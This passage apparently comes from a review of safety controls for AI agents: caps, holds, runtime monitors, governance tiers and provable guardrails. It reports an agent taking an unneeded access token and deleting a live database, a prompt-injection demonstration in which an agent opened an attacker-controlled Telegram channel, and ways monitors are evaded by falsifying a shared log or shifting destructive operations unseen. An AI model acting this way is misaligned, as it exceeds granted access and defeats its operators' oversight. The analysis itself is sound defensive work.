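regardless of how much the operator spends on review and reversal. In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and τ is 99%. Irreversible losses then make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and each costs at least $50,000, so the average over that 1% is at least $29,700. The simulated figure is higher, about $148,000, because most of the losses are well above $50,000. The operator's limit is $2,500. The cheapest set of controls that meets it removes about 99% of the irreversible harm through prevention.

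An operator can apply the formula before building anything, using only the smallest irreversible loss and its probability. If the result exceeds the acceptable loss and the theorem's assumptions hold, more monitoring won't help.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that reviewers cannot block an irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an operator has to defend this assumption for each system. If reviewers can block a share q of these actions, the lower limit shrinks to 1 − q times its original value.

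With their numbers, reviewers who block 90% would still leave an expected shortfall of about $14,800. Getting it below $2,500 would require them to block at least 98.3%, which is demanding, as is 99% prevention. The theorem therefore supports the more modest conclusion that review can replace prevention only if it is almost perfect.

In some of the monograph's own simulations, review does reduce catastrophic harm. In the simulation of single sessions, more review leads to fewer catastrophes, although some always remain. In a later simulation of one agent over time, catastrophic harm falls in proportion to the amount of review. For fleets, however, the same chapter again assumes that review has no effect on irreversible harm.

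The result also concerns an average, which combines probability and severity. Nagaraj and Lee describe prevention as the share of dangerous actions the operator has made impossible, but their formula reduces every loss by that share. If an operator blocks 99 of 100 ways to wire money, a transfer made the remaining way still costs just as much. Prevention limits severity only if it blocks every way to cause a loss of that size.

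### What monitoring can do while agents run

In their fourth chapter, Nagaraj and Lee consider runtime controls, which monitor agents as they work and step in when something looks wrong. Such controls can contain harm that builds up gradually, provided that

time to detect + time to react < time until the limit is breached.

In one example, a trading agent's borrowing starts to rise and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor checks the agent every 0.1 seconds, but each check gives only weak evidence, so the monitor needs about 35 checks to keep false alarms rare. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, so the control takes effect before a fifth of the 20 seconds has passed.

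If the monitor checked once a second, detection would take 35 seconds, but the limit would be reached in 20. With these numbers, the checks can be at most about 0.57 seconds apart. An operator could easily conclude that one check per second leaves plenty of time.

Adding more monitors doesn't always help. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record which files they affect. If the agent moves these operations from a scratch copy to the live code without changing their rate, no number of these monitors will detect the change. Similarly, if five monitors all read the same log, an attacker can evade all of them by falsifying it.

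For irreversible events, the chapter reaches a much stronger conclusion. If such an event occurs at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT),

and no number of monitors, alarm setting or power to intervene can change it. At a rate of 0.001 per hour, for example, the probability over 24 hours is 2.4%.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that runtime controls don't affect the rate. Taken literally, that assumption is too strong. An operator who switches the agents off after 12 hours halves the probability to 1.2%, because an agent that isn't running can't wire money. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a controller can't detect an instantaneous event before it happens, so a halt always comes too late. That is true if the event triggers the halt, but suspicious behaviour often comes first. The PocketOS agent found and took an access token before it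 deleted the database. A monitor that halted any agent holding an unexpected credential might have prevented the deletion if it acted quickly enough.

The formula also covers only the first irreversible event. If an agent wires $80,000 to a fraudster every ten minutes, stopping it after 25 minutes can't recover the first three payments, but it prevents any more. That limits the loss to $240,000, which is valuable for a payment system even though the stop doesn't change the probability of a first loss. If an agent releases a dangerous pathogen or deletes the only copy of a database, the first event may cause all the harm, so the monograph's conclusion applies much more strongly.

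### Holding an action before it takes effect

Many actions are irreversible only because a system carries them out at once. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result no longer holds if some time passes between the start of an action and the point of no return. The longer this delay is relative to the time needed to detect and react, the more a runtime control can achieve.

The monograph classifies a compulsory delay, a confirmation step or a staged commit (in which a system prepares a change before making it final) as prevention, because each changes what the agent can do. Its claim that only prevention works is therefore partly a matter of definition. For example, a bank that holds transfers for an hour so that staff can cancel suspicious ones would say it relies on review, but under the monograph's definition the hold is prevention that makes the review possible.

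For the refund agents, the effect of a hold is easy to calculate. If every refund waits for H hours and the retailer cancels all pending refunds D hours after the error takes effect, the loss is at most

hourly limit × (D − H),

or zero if D is less than H. Suppose refunds wait for 24 hours. An error that staff notice after four hours costs nothing in refunds, even without a cap. If they notice after 30 hours, six hours of refunds have gone out, which could cost $3.6 million without the cap and $120,000 with it.

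So a hold can reduce a loss to zero, but only if someone finds the error in time, agents cannot release payments early, and a cancellation reaches every pending payment. A hold with a cap is better than either alone, because the cap still limits the hourly loss if the hold is too short.

### When agents deal with outsiders

So far, the retailer has controlled every part of the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, according to the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents that interact:

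- Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. Each organisation can stop only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. Organisations may adopt common standards voluntarily, but an agent has to treat any other agent as untrustworthy until it has verified otherwise.

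An organisation can misjudge its own tier. The refund agents appear to be under singular governance, but Reid and colleagues warn that this changes when a customer uses their own agent. If a customer's browser agent files the claim, the retailer cannot inspect or stop that agent.

Some limits still hold in that case. For example, a payment service's cap of $20,000 an hour on payouts applies whether a claim comes from a person or an agent. Limits that depend on control over both sides are the most likely to fail.

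One company can't reverse another's actions by itself. Reid and colleagues describe unsanctioned transactions, in which an agent agrees to a deal that nobody authorised and the other side starts shipping goods or hiring subcontractors. A cap on payments doesn't prevent such deals. If a purchasing agent orders $500,000 of stock with payment due in 30 days, the company owes the money before it pays anything, so the cap would have to count commitments as well as payments.

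Agents can also leave the environment in which the limits apply. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent set up a new Telegram connection, through which it then accepted messages from an attacker's bot. Limits on the agreed channels do not cover a channel the agent creates, so Reid and colleagues recommend letting agents connect only to services on an approved list.

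Even if every organisation's own limit works, nobody may be limiting the total. Suppose 1,000 retailers rent the same refund agents and each has a cap of $20,000 an hour. A shared error can cost them $20 million an hour in total, while each retailer sees only its own $20,000. Under federated governance, the operator of the shared environment could add a common cap, or an automatic pause like the one the futures exchange used during the 2010 crash. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. They also suggest pauses with undisclosed trigger levels, so that participants' agents can't learn to stay just below them. They argue that when agents draw on a common resource, the shared rules have to enforce restraint, because an organisation that holds its own agents back will lose out to others that don't.

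In an open environment, nobody has the authority to pause every agent, so an organisation under attack has to rely on limits at its own boundary, as Hugging Face did when it cut off OpenAI's agents.

### Provable limits

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system stays within a limit instead of inferring it from tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that a violation is impossible or only that its probability is below some figure.

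For the refund cap, the specification in such a proof would be that refunds never exceed $20,000 in any 60 minutes. Engineers would only need to prove that the payment service refuses every request that would exceed the cap, not anything about the language model behind the agents. This is realistic because the service can be a short program with fixed rules. But if the world model leaves out vouchers, the retailer could still lose $300,000 an hour through them, even if the proof is correct.

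Many harms don't pass through a single payment service, so limiting them requires predicting what an action will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an oracle, a predictor that considers many hypotheses about how the world works and weights each based on the evidence. Before an agent acts, the oracle estimates the probability of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

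The main idea is to take seriously any hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming. Suppose an agent wants to run an unfamiliar command. A hypothesis with 95% of the weight gives a 0.1% chance of harm, and another with 5% of the weight gives a 60% chance. The weighted average is 3.1%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 5% threshold would allow the command. A cautious guardrail would use the 60% estimate and block the command, since the alarming hypothesis may be true.

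To turn this into a guarantee, the guardrail needs a lower bound on the weight of the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance is at least 1 − δ that its weight never falls below δ × w, however much evidence comes in. For example, if w is 1% and δ is 5%, the guardrail has to include every hypothesis with a weight of at least 0.05%. There could be as many as 2,000 of these, and the one that predicts the most harm determines the decision, so a guardrail with this guarantee blocks many harmless actions.

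The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be among those the oracle considers. If none of them allows for a command also deleting the backups, the estimate of harm may be far too low. Bengio and colleagues treat their results as theoretical and leave turning them into practical guardrails as an open problem. A real oracle would have to approximate the weights, and errors in the approximation could invalidate the guarantee.

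In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and other colleagues develop the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for agents that do. The proposal addresses the worry that the guardrail might be untrustworthy, but it still depends on a good model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build models detailed enough for the threats that matter most. He argues that a proof holds for a mathematical description, and that people rarely have a complete description of a physical or social system, or enough data about its current state. His objection is strong against a proof that an AI will never contribute to a pandemic, but weak against a proof about a payment service.

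Groups of agents raise two further difficulties. Like a limit per session, a limit on the probability of harm per action doesn't cap the total. And a guardrail that assesses each action separately can miss harm that actions cause only in combination. In the bank run described earlier, it could approve all 1,000 withdrawals, since none of them would have caused a loss on its own. So the world model has to include what the other agents are likely to do.

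### What the limits cost

Each of these limits also stops or slows some useful work. Suppose valid refunds rise to $30,000 an hour after a holiday. With a cap of $20,000 an hour, $10,000 of valid refunds goes unpaid each hour, and after eight hours customers are waiting for $80,000. The retailer could raise the cap to $40,000 an hour, but that would double the most it could lose in two hours, from $40,000 to $80,000.

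A shared cap also lets an attacker block refunds for everyone else by filing enough false claims to use up the allowance every hour. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem without an attacker, in a team of agents that share a daily quota for an online service. Each agent uses the quota freely for its own task, and all of them stall when it runs out. The retailer could reserve part of the allowance for long-standing customers, though this would make the cap more complicated.

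Human review takes time and attention. If a person needs one minute for each case, the retailer needs 100 reviewers to check all 6,000 cases an hour, which defeats the purpose of using agents. If only 300 cases an hour need a person, five reviewers are enough. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Fixed rules would block the most dangerous actions and approve the harmless ones, and people would decide the rest. This reduces "approval fatigue", in which reviewers who see too many requests approve them by reflex. But because each $100 refund looks harmless by itself, the rules could approve all 6,000.

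Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, because an operator otherwise can't know whether its reviewers block 98% of dangerous actions or 50%.

How much harm a delay causes depends on the task. A customer can usually wait a day for a refund, but a trading agent that waits a day is useless, and delaying an agent that restores power after a fault could be dangerous. Where a delay isn't possible, capping the size of each action is often the better choice. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms enforce such limits before an order reaches the market, because nobody can take back a completed trade.

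Removing an ability altogether can be the most expensive way to limit harm. In the monograph's example, prevention accounts for about 45% of the total cost of controls, though the prices are invented. If the retailer let its agents only draft refunds, people would have to issue every payment. But removal has a lasting advantage over monitoring, which has to improve whenever attackers do. Even the most capable attacker can't use a permission that an agent doesn't have, unless the attacker finds a way to restore it.

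The easiest permissions to remove are those the agents never needed. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment and did not need to be able to delete the live database. Other permissions are central to the job. Huang and Zhou say the main challenge in designing an agent's controls is finding the tightest restrictions that still let it do its work. For the refund agents, the cap must be at least the amount that honest customers are owed in a busy hour, and the retailer has to be able to afford losing that much if the agents pay it out by mistake.
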